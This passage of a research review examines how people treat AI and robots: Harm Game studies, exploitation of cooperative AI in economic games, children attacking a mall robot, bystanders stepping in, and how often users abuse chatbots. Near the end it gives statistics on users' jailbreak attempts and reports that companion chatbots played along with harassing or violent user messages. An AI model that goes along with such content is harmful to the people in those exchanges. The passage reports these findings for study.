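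Caviola calls the participants in the earlier version reluctant, although they chose harm more often than not. The word makes sense if they are compared with someone who cares only about money and would harm the AI every time. Participants gave up 40% of the available bonuses in the earlier version and 53% in the current one. But someone who picked at random would harm the AI in 1.5 rounds on average, which isn't far from the average in either version. Some participants may have had no firm view, or may have tried both options to see what each one did.

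The same average can also come from very different groups. If 53% of people never harmed the AI and the rest harmed it all three times, the average would be 1.4. It would also be 1.4 if 60% harmed the AI once and 40% harmed it twice. A person who refuses three times in a row probably has a settled objection. Someone who harms the AI once and then stops may have been upset by its reaction, or may just have satisfied their curiosity.

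### Paying to spare something that cannot suffer

Many of Allen and Caviola's participants gave up money to spare the AI, even though they doubted that it could suffer.

In the earlier version, the few participants who strongly believed in the AI's suffering cannot have been responsible for all the restraint. The average rating before the game was 9.5, so at most 19% of participants can have given the AI a rating of 50 or more, even if everyone else answered zero. If that 19% had all refused in every round, they would account for 0.57 of the 1.2 rounds in which the average participant refrained. At least half of the restraint therefore came from people who thought the AI had less than half a human's capacity to suffer. With the higher ratings from after the game, the same calculation gives at least 24%.

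Weak belief could still have played a part, since a rating of 9.5 isn't zero. Someone who suspects that an AI might feel a little could reasonably give up a small bonus to avoid the risk of hurting it. Most respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted much more confidence than that before they would grant an AI moral consideration, but they weren't asked to weigh it against a small sum of money.

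Caviola reports the average rating of the AI's capacity to feel and the average number of harmful choices, but not whether people who attributed more feeling to the AI harmed it less. The abstract of the current version lists several characteristics associated with harming the AI, and attributed sentience is not among them, which is weak evidence that it made little difference. Even if it did make a difference, the correlation might be small because so many ratings were probably near the bottom of the scale.

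The game did little to change what people believed. According to Caviola, participants tended to see the AI's expressions of feeling as pretence. He also describes a study in which people imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a friendly colleague called Emma, who turns out to be an AI. Participants read that experts unanimously agreed that Emma had real feelings, yet 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. People's beliefs about machine feeling seem hard to change with words, and how they acted in the Harm Game didn't depend on a change in belief.

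These results don't show that participants acted against their moral views, because the ratings measured how sentient they thought the AI was, not how much moral concern they had for it. When the researchers asked people in the earlier version why they had been reluctant to harm the AI, many said it was "just wrong". Their moral objection apparently didn't depend on the AI having feelings. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people likewise rated a Roomba higher on moral concern than on feeling. If a researcher had asked participants beforehand only whether the AI could suffer, the answers would have suggested that they would take every bonus. Their choices might have been easier to predict from whether they thought it was wrong to make the AI describe suffering.

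### Who took the money

Women and older participants were more reluctant to harm the AI. People who scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of remorse, were more willing to do so.

The result for selfishness reveals little about AI, since selfish people should take the bonus more often in any game that pays them to cause harm. The result for psychopathy is more interesting. A callous person is presumably less disturbed by a description of pain, whoever or whatever produces it, so the result suggests that people bring some of their usual reactions to suffering into the game. But callous people also tend to be selfish, so the two results may partly reflect the same thing.

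Age made a similar difference in a game with no money at stake. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* reports on 244 people who tossed a virtual ball with an AI agent and another player. When they felt that the other player was leaving the agent out, they tended to throw it the ball, even though it hadn't complained. Older participants did this more, perhaps because they are less used to virtual agents or more considerate in general.

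### Other reasons to turn down a bonus

Caviola suggests that a critical test of how real AI sentience seems to people is whether they will make tangible sacrifices for an AI, such as giving up resources they had meant for themselves. In the Harm Game, a small version of this test, people gave up money for the AI while rating its capacity to suffer close to zero. This makes the test hard to interpret, because either the ratings understate what people believed or people give up money for reasons unrelated to sentience.

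The bonus was small, so each refusal shows only that a participant preferred sparing the AI to having a small sum, not that they cared a great deal. But the bonus's size doesn't explain why they refused at all, because someone with no reason to spare the AI would take even a few cents. Raising the bonus would show how much they cared. If most people gave in at a dollar, their concern was real but slight. If some still refused at fifty dollars, it would be hard to dismiss their restraint as a gesture that cost them little.

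Participants also knew that researchers would see their choices. They may have wanted to look decent, and a chatbot that describes its agony makes the decent choice fairly obvious. The link with psychopathy doesn't count against this explanation, because callous people may also care less about what a researcher thinks of them. A better test would let participants make choices that researchers could not trace to them. Bostyn and colleagues, who ran the mouse experiment at Ghent, suspected that the wish to look virtuous affects imagined choices more than real ones, but a choice over a trivial amount of money may be closer to an imagined one.

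Some people may have avoided harming the AI to spare themselves from reading a vivid account of suffering, which is unpleasant even when the reader knows it is fiction. Saving time is a less likely motive, since in the earlier version the AI's thanks were as detailed as its complaints. The decline in harm over the rounds fits self-protection well, because participants who had harmed the AI once knew what they would have to read if they did it again. But the decline fits concern for the AI just as well, and it also fits curiosity that was satisfied by harming the AI once.

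Hiding the text from some participants would help to separate these motives. All participants would know that the AI writes its account of suffering, but only half would have to read it. In the other half, people who wanted to avoid an unpleasant passage should take the money, while people who thought the act was wrong should still refuse. If both halves refused equally often, unpleasant reading would be a poor explanation for the refusals.

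### Cruelty as a sign of character

According to Caviola, participants in the earlier version called harming the AI "just wrong", and many said it reflected bad moral character or a broader tendency to harm others. Some people who watched videos of robot abuse objected on similar grounds, without claiming that the robot had suffered.

Writers on the ethics of AI often make a related argument, that cruelty can become a habit. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, describes this worry, which is much like Kant's about animals. Regev (2026), in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, says that the case for being polite to AI "has nothing to do with the AI". The habit argument is that cruelty changes a person, whereas Allen and Caviola's participants mostly seem to have meant that it reveals what the person is already like. Someone could accept that harming a chatbot is a bad sign without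 believing that three rounds of a game would make anybody crueller.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that how people treat robots can reveal vice but not virtue. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, quote him as saying that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness" but that he has no such intuition about virtuous behaviour. In his view, a virtuous act needs practical wisdom, meaning good judgement about what a situation calls for, and someone who showers kindness on a thing that can't feel has misjudged the situation. A person can be cruel without such judgement, simply by enjoying cruelty or not minding it.

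Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, replies that vice takes practical wisdom too, since a person who wants to hurt a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. This reply seems weak, because knowing how to damage something is a skill, and a clumsy person can be just as cruel as a skilful one. A simpler objection is that people generally react more strongly to bad behaviour than to good. If so, Sparrow's intuition might reflect that general bias rather than anything special about robots.

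Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. They wrote 40 short stories in which a person treats a robot in ways ranging from very bad to very good, and sorted them into ten levels of moral permissibility. Each of 146 US adults read four stories from a single level. For each story, they rated the person's character on 24 items covering prudence, justice, courage and temperance, then rated how permissible the act was. People who share Sparrow's intuition should mark a cruel person down further than they mark a kind person up.

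The average ratings didn't show the asymmetry that Sparrow's view implies. On a scale from 1 to 10, the people in the worst stories averaged 3.1 for character and those in the best stories 7.9, both 2.4 points from the midpoint. Wang and colleagues also fitted curves to the relation between permissibility and character. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply among bad acts and flattens out among good ones as Sparrow's view implies, explained 38% to 43% of the variation, depending on the virtue. A straight line explained 43% to 49%, and a cubic curve about 50% to 55%. The researchers treat the cubic curve's better fit as evidence of symmetry.

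The cubic curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because every cubic is symmetrical around some point, and that point need not be where people switch from blame to praise. Comparing the quadratic curve with the straight line is more convincing. A quadratic can bend in one direction, as Sparrow's asymmetry requires, but it explained at most half a percentage point more.

The measure of permissibility is a bigger problem. It combined three questions, and people's answers to them barely agreed with one another. Their reliability was 0.288, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Such noisy ratings make a bend in the curve hard to detect. Comparing the best and worst stories directly doesn't avoid the problem, since the researchers used the same three questions to choose them. Permissibility is also an awkward way to measure kindness, because petting a robot dog and rescuing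 one from a fire are both entirely permissible, even though the rescue takes far more courage.

The result is therefore modest evidence against the claim that people judge robot-related vice more strongly than robot-related virtue. It can't refute Sparrow's view that kindness to a robot isn't really virtuous, because 146 people could share a mistake. The participants were also judging strangers in hypothetical cases, whereas players in the Harm Game were deciding how to act themselves.

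The reasons those players gave sound like Sparrow's view, since they described harming the AI as bad rather than sparing it as kind. But the researchers had asked them why they were reluctant to harm it, so the question may have shaped the answers. The game can't separate the two motives, because anyone who refrains both avoids the suffering and receives thanks. Adding a neutral reply as an option could show whether people would pay to avoid the suffering, to receive the thanks, or both. On Sparrow's view, they would have much more reason to pay to avoid the suffering than to receive the thanks.

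### Exploiting machines that cooperate

In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played economic games with either a human or an AI partner. The study included nine experiments, with four classic games and a new one, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*. Participants expected the AI to cooperate as much as a human would, but they cooperated less with it, only when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

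In the Trust game, for example, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player to choose. The second player then either shares, so that both get 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Points were worth real money. In the United States, 100 points were worth two dollars, so a second player who betrayed a trusting partner earned 60 cents more than one who shared.

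People treated the AI worse even though they had predicted that it would cooperate, so distrust can't explain the difference. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for selfish ends once they realise it "will be cooperative no matter what". The Next Web (2021) quotes her colleague Bahador Bahrami saying that people "are fine with letting the machine down". *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people behave more selfishly towards such players and try to exploit them. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated more against machines than against humans, and so preferred to play with machines.

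The pattern may not hold everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 from the earlier experiments in the United States. In one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table shows how many people cooperated.

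| Country | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 36% |
| Japan | 42% | 41% |

Participants in Japan treated human and AI partners alike and felt much the same about exploiting either, whereas Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans. The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did. One possible reason for the Japanese result is that more people in Japan believe robots can have emotions, although some surveys also find that people there view robots less favourably than Westerners do. The difference in how Americans treated humans and AI in this game is not very secure by itself. With about 100 people in each group, it is significant on the one-sided test the researchers used, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The other games and earlier research make it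 more believable.

### Described pain and lost points

The two lines of research seem to conflict because they use different baselines. Allen and Caviola find restraint when they compare their participants with people who would take every bonus, whereas Karpus and colleagues find exploitation when they compare how people treat AI with how they treat humans. Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma means giving up money, so the 36% of Americans who cooperated with an AI also made a sacrifice to benefit a machine. Allen and Caviola's participants might have taken far fewer bonuses if the victim had been human, and the AI would then have looked exploited in their study too.

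Some of the contrast remains, since participants in the Harm Game called harming the AI wrong while Karpus's American players hardly felt guilty. One explanation is that the AI in the Harm Game complained, which could trigger the same habits that a crying person does, as the media equation predicts. The pleas of physical robots seem to work similarly. Karpus's players saw only symbols and points. They also played a single game, so they never had to face a partner again after exploiting it.

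But the ball-tossing experiment suggests that a silent loss can move people too. Perhaps it matters more whether the loss makes sense as an injury. Being left out of a game or being in pain would be bad for anyone who could feel, so a person who imagines the AI as someone can easily imagine it minding. But an AI has nothing to buy with points, and even a person who was sure it had feelings might not think that losing 70 points would hurt it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not see machines as something that exploitation can "hurt". They also suggest that people may give a machine less credit for cooperating because, unlike a human partner, it hasn't had to overcome a temptation to be selfish.

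The rules of the situation probably matter too. In an economic game, taking the larger payoff is a normal way to play, and a player who does so against a machine may feel clever. Making a chatbot describe agony for a small bonus looks more like cruelty. This would explain why people mention character in the chatbot case but feel little guilt in the game, even though both acts take something from a machine for profit. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 people judged descriptions of AIs with different combinations of 11 features. Cooperation and emotional expression were among the features that most increased how wrong people thought it was to harm an AI. People who hold this view may still exploit a cooperative AI in a game because they don't think of beating it as harm.

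People do sometimes care whether a machine loses money, though. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as they did to punish unfair humans. Paying to cause a loss would be pointless if the loss didn't matter to them at all. Punishing the algorithm seems to satisfy a sense of justice, whatever the algorithm feels. So the money someone gives up over a machine measures the strength of their motive, which may be to spare the machine or to get even with it.

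Signs of hurt also had a different effect in those experiments, where a punished machine that sounded hurt could strengthen people's sense that justice had been done. In the Harm Game, the AI had done nothing to deserve its treatment, and many people preferred to leave it alone. A display of pain can apparently discourage people from harming an innocent machine but reassure them that they were right to punish a guilty one.

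Researchers could test how much the display of suffering matters by swapping it between the two games. In the Trust Game, an AI that lost its 70 points would describe how betrayed it felt. In the Harm Game, the AI would say nothing, and a message would report that it had lost some points. If people became kinder in the first game and greedier in the second, the display would be the main reason for the difference. If little changed, the difference would more likely come from what people think counts as fair play.

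## Children who attacked a robot in a shopping mall

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave people the chance to harm a machine and often told them to do it. Children in a shopping complex in Osaka, Japan, kicked and punched a robot without anyone asking them to. Most told interviewers that the robot was like a human, and about half reportedly thought that their attack was painful or stressful for it.

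### A robot that flees towards adults

The robot was a Robovie 2, which Dražen Brščić and colleagues operated remotely as it patrolled the mall. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they didn't move, it went in the opposite direction. Some children kept blocking it on purpose, which could escalate to insults, kicks and punches. One child called the robot an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

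Brščić and colleagues found that children abused the robot mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. The researchers programmed the robot to estimate the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person. This reduced the abuse, but Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to interrupt its work to escape.

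The manoeuvre presumably worked without changing what the children thought about the robot. They may have stopped at least partly because an adult was watching and they expected to be told off.

### What the attackers said

Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children in the mall who had just committed serious abuse of the robot, including physical contact. They got 23 valid interviews, with children aged five to nine. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% called the robot humanlike and 13% called it machinelike, which would be 17 and 3 children. Most had attacked it out of curiosity about its reactions or for enjoyment. Nishiwaki and colleagues also list peer pressure as a common reason.

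It is less clear how many of the children thought the robot could feel pain. IEEE Spectrum reports that half believed their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) describes what seems to be the same result as about half seeing the robot as capable of perceiving its environment. A child could believe that the robot perceived a punch without believing that it felt pain, so fewer than half may have thought that the robot suffered.

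Even so, these interviews are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the idea that people who see a mind in a machine will hold back from harming it. In surveys, people who think a machine can feel tend to show more moral concern for it. In Osaka, children who apparently saw the robot as a humanlike being hit it anyway, and its humanlike qualities may have been part of the attraction, since an object that doesn't react offers little to a child who wants to see how a victim responds. Keijsers and colleagues argue that bullying, which aims to hurt, only makes sense if the bully thinks the target can be intimidated or humiliated. On this view, seeing a mind in a robot also gives people a reason to bully it. Children who bully other children presumably know that their victims can suffer, and it would be strange if the same belief protected a robot better.

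Keijsers and colleagues tested the idea on adults by varying what they were told about a robot's mind. In an online experiment, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot. Those told that it could think and feel condemned the mistreatment slightly more than those told that it couldn't (3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.034). In a second experiment, 67 people read that Vector, a palm-sized toy robot, either had a mind or didn't, and then tried out commands on it. Afterwards they chose one of four reviews to display beside it at the laboratory's open day, some of them condescending, including one that called Vector "just a silly little robot". People who had read that Vector had a mind were no less likely to humiliate it.

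This supports the pattern in the mall, and random assignment makes it better evidence about cause than the interviews. But 67 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and choosing a mocking review is a very mild form of abuse. Participants could also have believed that Vector had feelings but doubted that it could read the review.

### Children who left the robot alone

The biggest weakness of the interviews is that they covered only children who had attacked the robot, so they cannot show whether children who thought it could be hurt were more or less likely to attack it. Suppose that 200 children came across the robot and 23 attacked it. Of those 23, 12 thought it could be hurt and 11 did not, an almost even split like the one in Osaka. If 160 of the 200 children thought it could be hurt, they would have attacked it far less often than the others (7.5% against 27.5%). If only 50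 thought so, they would have attacked it more often (24% against 7%).

The interviews therefore show only that believing a robot has a mind isn't always enough to stop a child from hurting it. They can't show whether the belief makes an attack less likely. So few children were interviewed that the share of attackers who held the belief could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The children's answers are also hard to interpret. A five-year-old might call a robot humanlike because it has a head and talks. Children who have just been caught hitting something may say that it hurt because adults usually want them to admit it. Others may never have thought about pain until the interviewer raised it, in which case they didn't believe they were hurting the robot while they were hitting it.

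Children can be gentle with robots in other settings. In a demonstration by the radio show Radiolab, described in IEEE Spectrum, children held a doll, a hamster and a Furby, a talking robot toy, upside down. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried about hurting it even though they said they knew it was a toy. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a Robovie, and all of them interacted with it socially, both verbally and physically. These children were older than those in the mall, and an experimenter ran the sessions, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

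### How an attack spreads

Other children were probably a major cause of the attacks. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, studied recordings of nine children who had seriously abused a robot and divided the process into approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then checked this account against 12 hours of data on 522 children who visited the area and 40 hours of data that included 363 children who physically abused the robot.

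Children were more likely to approach the robot when others were there. They were also more likely to start mild or physical abuse when another child was already doing it, and physical abuse tended to become severe when others joined in or encouraged it. These are correlations, and friends who go to a mall together may already be equally boisterous, but the results fit Brščić's finding that abuse happened mainly in groups. A child who believes that kicking hurts the robot might still kick it because friends are laughing.

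A person who attacks a robot may not have a settled attitude toward it. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2024) watched 72 hours of video of a robot that handed out leaflets in a mall. The robot dropped a leaflet 47 times and people helped it 19 times. One of the helpers had abused it earlier.

Nishiwaki and colleagues tried to stop the process early by making a robot express anger at a child who obstructed it. They tested three styles of anger with children in a laboratory. The furious robot turned from side to side and shouted lines such as "Get out of the way, now!" The quiet one looked down and warned that it was getting angry. The scolding one told the child that victims almost always find bullying unpleasant. Only the furious robot reduced the number of obstructions.

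It may have worked by startling or frightening the children. If so, people who see a mind in a robot can hold back because they fear what it will do next, even if they feel no sympathy for it. The scolding robot came closest to asking the children to consider its feelings, but its failure doesn't prove that such appeals are useless. To make it seem intelligent, the researchers had given it language slightly too difficult for a child.

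### Whether adults step in

People who watch a video of robot abuse often condemn it, but doing so requires nothing more of them. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) found that most people called bullying wrong whether the victim was a robot or a human, but were less willing to intervene for the robot. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) observed what people did when the abuse happened beside them.

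Each of the 48 adult participants sat with a small toy robot called Cozmo and a confederate posing as another participant, supposedly to test a game for learning Braille. After the experimenter left the room, the confederate mistreated the robot when he made mistakes. At first he only insulted it, but later he also lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over.

| What participants did or said | People (of 48) |
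|---|---|
| Set the robot upright | 45 |
| Set it upright in front of the confederate | 38 |
| Discouraged the abuse verbally | 27 |
| Said afterwards that they had intervened | 27 |
| Moved the robot during the task | 16 |
| Explicitly told the confederate to stop | 0 |

The share who intervened could therefore be 94%, 56% or zero, depending on what counts as intervening. Setting the robot upright is the weakest evidence of concern, because many people would also pick up a cup that someone had knocked over. When participants explained why they had helped, the most common reason was feeling bad for the robot (18 responses). Another 11 said the abuse didn't seem right, but 14 wanted the robot to work, 9 wanted to avoid breaking it, and 6 liked things to be orderly.

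Most of the verbal objections were indirect. One of the bluntest was "You probably shouldn't do that." Some people who did not intervene thought a stranger's treatment of an object was his own business. One feared "being judged for caring about the robot", so people who say nothing to an abuser may still disapprove.

Even a few minutes later, people's reports of whether they had intervened were a poor guide to what they had done. Twenty-seven people discouraged the abuse and 27 said they had intervened, but these were not all the same people. Nine of the 21 who said they had not intervened had made discouraging comments on video. Ten of those who said they had intervened had neither commented on the abuse nor moved or touched the robot in response to it, though some of them may have been thinking of setting it upright.

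Tan and colleagues also varied the robot's behavior. For half of the participants, it looked happy when someone answered correctly and sad when they didn't. For the other half, it was indifferent. When the robot reacted to answers, more people said they had intervened (17 of 24, compared with 10 of 24), but fewer moved the robot (4 compared with 12). The researchers suspect that people felt freer to move the indifferent robot because it had no clear role in the task.

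The robot either ignored the abuse, reacted with sadness and anger, or looked sad and then shut down for 15 seconds. People rated the verbal mistreatment as worse when the robot shut down (6.6 out of 7, compared with about 5.1 for the other reactions). They were also more distressed when it shut down than when it reacted emotionally, but they were not significantly more likely to step in. With only 16 people for each reaction, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

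Joe Connolly and colleagues at Yale University found the reverse in 2020. Their participants intervened more but didn't report more empathy. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes how a participant, a confederate of the researchers and three Cozmo robots built structures from blocks. Whenever one of the robots made a mistake, the confederate abused it, and eventually he threw it across the table. The other two robots either did nothing or turned towards the victim and looked sad. Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad, but they didn't rate the abuse as worse or say they felt more for the victim. The article doesn't give rates of intervention.

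The researchers suggest that people may have felt empathy without noticing it, or taken the other robots' indifference as a sign that the group accepted the abuse. A simpler possibility is that the confederate's words made a difference. In the version with sad robots, he also remarked that they "looked sad for him", so participants knew that the abuser himself had noticed something wrong, which may have made it easier to object.

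In a pilot version, the robot accidentally destroyed a structure that the humans had built, and one participant mildly mistreated the robot after seeing the confederate do so. Adults, like the children in Osaka, may copy how others treat a robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that both bystander experiments took place in laboratories with small robots and only two people present, so it is unclear whether anyone would step in on a crowded street.

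### Delivery robots

Adults also attack robots without a researcher's encouragement. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that people have kicked, beaten and defaced food delivery robots in cities across the United States. It also notes that the robots collect large amounts of data, which could give people a reason to resent the companies that run them.

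Such a grievance differs from indifference to machines, which removes one reason not to kick a robot but doesn't give anyone a reason to kick it. Most people are indifferent to parking meters and leave them alone. Someone angry at a company may damage its robot because that costs the owner money, and might do so even if they felt slightly sorry for the machine. Their conduct would then show a good deal about their opinion of the company but little about the moral standing they grant to robots.

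Popular Science describes two further motives. Automated machines such as self-driving cars and factory robots can remind people of jobs they may lose. The neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska suggests that people also ostracise robots as members of an out-group. If so, they are hostile to the robot itself.

People can also block a robot for different reasons. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports that Carolyn Marvin put herself in front of a delivery robot on October 14, 2026, and not for the first time. The children in Osaka also began by standing in a robot's way, but Marvin, who says she will do it again despite being arrested, is probably not just curious about how the robot will react.

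Researchers could separate these motives by sending out identical robots under different names, such as a delivery company's and a local hospital's. People who are angry at the company should spare the hospital's robot, while people who dislike robots or enjoy provoking them should attack both. Also testing a plain box on wheels that couldn't react would help show how much people attack robots to get a reaction.

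News reports of attacks on robots don't show how common attacks are. Finding that out would also require counting the people who leave robots alone. HitchBOT, a Canadian robot, was designed to hitchhike, not to make deliveries for a company. Vandals, apparently adults, attacked it in the United States. By then, according to IEEE Spectrum, strangers had helped it travel thousands of miles.

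## Insulting and abusing chatbots

It is easier to measure how often people abuse chatbots than how often they attack robots, because conversation logs include polite conversations too. The people in these logs are also usually not following an experimenter's instructions. In the largest recent analysis, about 1 in 110 messages contained mistreatment of the chatbot, but estimates vary widely depending on what researchers count as abuse and whose conversations they read.

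### Early counts

Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam were among the first to study abuse of chatbots. In *I hate you!* (2008), they analysed the words people used with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that had won a 2005 prize for humanlike conversation. About 10% of the word stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with explicit sex. These percentages describe vocabulary, so they don't show what share of messages or people were abusive. De Angeli and Brahnam thought the media equation needed qualifying because research supporting it had often left out people's ruder responses.

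*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected messages that people had sent to three chatbots. One was a version of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitates a psychotherapist, and its conversations dated from 2002 to 2007. Another was Alana, which spoke with users of Amazon's Alexa in 2017 and 2018. The third, CarbonBot, was a Facebook Messenger bot for selling people carbon offsets for their flights. Eight gender studies students rated the messages on a scale from 1 (not abusive) to −3 (strongly abusive), and any rating below zero counted as abuse.

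By this definition, 27% of the ratings for Alana, 21% for ELIZA and 6.7% for CarbonBot were abusive. Only the CarbonBot figure is an estimate of how common abuse was, because the researchers used every message. For Alana and ELIZA, they deliberately included many conversations with offensive words to have enough abuse to study. Even the 6.7% includes remarks that the raters considered impolite but still conversational. One of the dataset's examples of implicit abuse is "but i think you should quit your job".

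Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse, sexism 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12%. Nearly all of the abuse (92%) targeted the system rather than a third person. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two systems. ELIZA also has a female-sounding name, so Cercas Curry and her co-authors suggest that a name alone may not be enough to trigger gender stereotypes. Alana's users also spoke, while the other systems' users typed, but earlier work by Brahnam and De Angeli likewise found that female chatbots attract more sexualised abuse than male ones.

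### One and a half million messages

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, and on a related demonstration site. The researchers searched the 1.5 million user messages using both a list of hostile or coercive phrases addressed to the model and labels from OpenAI's moderation tool, which marks text as harassing, sexual, violent and so on.

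At least one method flagged 4.96% of the messages, but most of these were not attacks on the chatbot. When Zeng and colleagues had another language model check a sample, only 11.5% of the messages flagged for profanity contained profanity aimed at the chatbot, and 30% of those flagged for insults were real insults. Of the messages that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate, 8% targeted the chatbot. Most of the rest asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes.

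After correcting for such false alarms, the researchers estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the chatbot. This correction doesn't account for abuse that both methods missed. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but if even 5% of unflagged messages contained mistreatment, those messages would outnumber all the cases behind the 0.90% figure. The estimate may therefore be much too low, at least if mistreatment is defined broadly enough to include asking for toxic content.

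In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online, to encourage them to reflect on their behavior. About a fifth of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including swearing, dismissing the bot and trying to jailbreak it (get it to ignore its restrictions). These people had not sought out a chatbot, and it was asking them about their own bad behavior, so we can't infer much about ordinary users from this figure.

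| System | What counted as abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CarbonBot, 2019–2020 | Anything impolite or worse | 6.7% of ratings |
| 25 language models, 2023 | Anything flagged by either method | 4.96% of user messages |
| The same models | Mistreatment of the chatbot, corrected for false alarms | 0.90% of user messages |
| Chatbots in *Taming Toxic Talk* | Swearing, dismissiveness or jailbreaking | 21% of conversations |

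None of these figures gives the share of people who abuse chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and 900 of the 100,000 messages are abusive. Nine people could have sent only abusive messages, which would suggest that a few people behave very differently from everyone else. Or 900 people could have sent one abusive message each, which would suggest that almost anyone can be rude to a chatbot occasionally.

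Zeng and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to chatbots in general. People visit a comparison site to test models, often by trying to break them. The conversations are more than three years old, and people now use much better models for a far wider range of work.

### Testing, frustration and role-play

Many of the cases that passed the checks had little to do with anger. Jailbreaks were the most common, at an estimated 0.35% of messages, followed by sexual coercion at 0.32%. Profanity aimed at the chatbot made up only about 0.09%. Many people had copied their jailbreaks from one another. The 6,403 messages that the phrase list flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts. Someone who pastes in a ready-made prompt to see whether it works is testing the software and may have no feelings about the chatbot.

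Jailbreak attempts were concentrated in the first message of a conversation, while insults and threats increased as it went on. This suggests that people who tried to jailbreak a model had usually planned to, but many of those who insulted one had become annoyed with it during the conversation.

Users were more likely to be hostile just after the chatbot had apologised, which is also consistent with frustration. The pattern held for 20 of the 23 models that Zeng and colleagues could compare. An apology might irritate people, especially if the chatbot then fails to fix the problem. But chatbots mostly apologise when something has gone wrong, so the mistake may have made the user angry, rather than the apology. Models that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, which counts against the idea that apologising generally provokes abuse.

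The amount of abuse also varied greatly between models. The moderation tool flagged harassment in 0.5% of conversations with Claude 1 and 7.2% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. The models differed most in how hostile people were in their first message, before the model had said anything. The differences were much smaller after the model had replied. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes from the kind of users each model attracts. They can't rule out that the same people wrote different opening messages for different models, since someone who wants obscene text may save the request for a model known to produce it.

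Role-play is hard to separate from abuse because a user threatening a character in a story may use the same words as one threatening the chatbot. Only 35% of the messages flagged by both the phrase list and the moderation tool were hostile towards the chatbot. Most of the others were erotica or role-play full of swearing.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, make this problem worse. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users usually introduced the harmful content in the dialogues studied. The chatbots played along in about 60% to 70% of their replies to sexual and violent messages, and in about 45% of their replies to harassment. The paper treats these exchanges as signs of toxic relationships. Some probably are, but the study identified them with OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool can't tell an abusive relationship from a violent story that the user enjoys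 writing with the chatbot, so someone would have to ask the user.

### Humanlike chatbots and their replies

*What's to bullying a bot?* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) examined 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that people talk to for fun. Users made more aggressive and more sexual remarks when Cleverbot behaved in a more humanlike way. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly abused chatbots because they see them as mere programs.

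This fits the same researchers' argument about why people bully robots, and the interviews with children in Osaka. But the researchers didn't control how humanlike Cleverbot was, so the abuse may have come first. Cleverbot draws on what earlier users have typed, so insulting it may prompt a sharp retort that sounds very human. People who find the conversation convincing may also stay longer and say more of everything, including insults.

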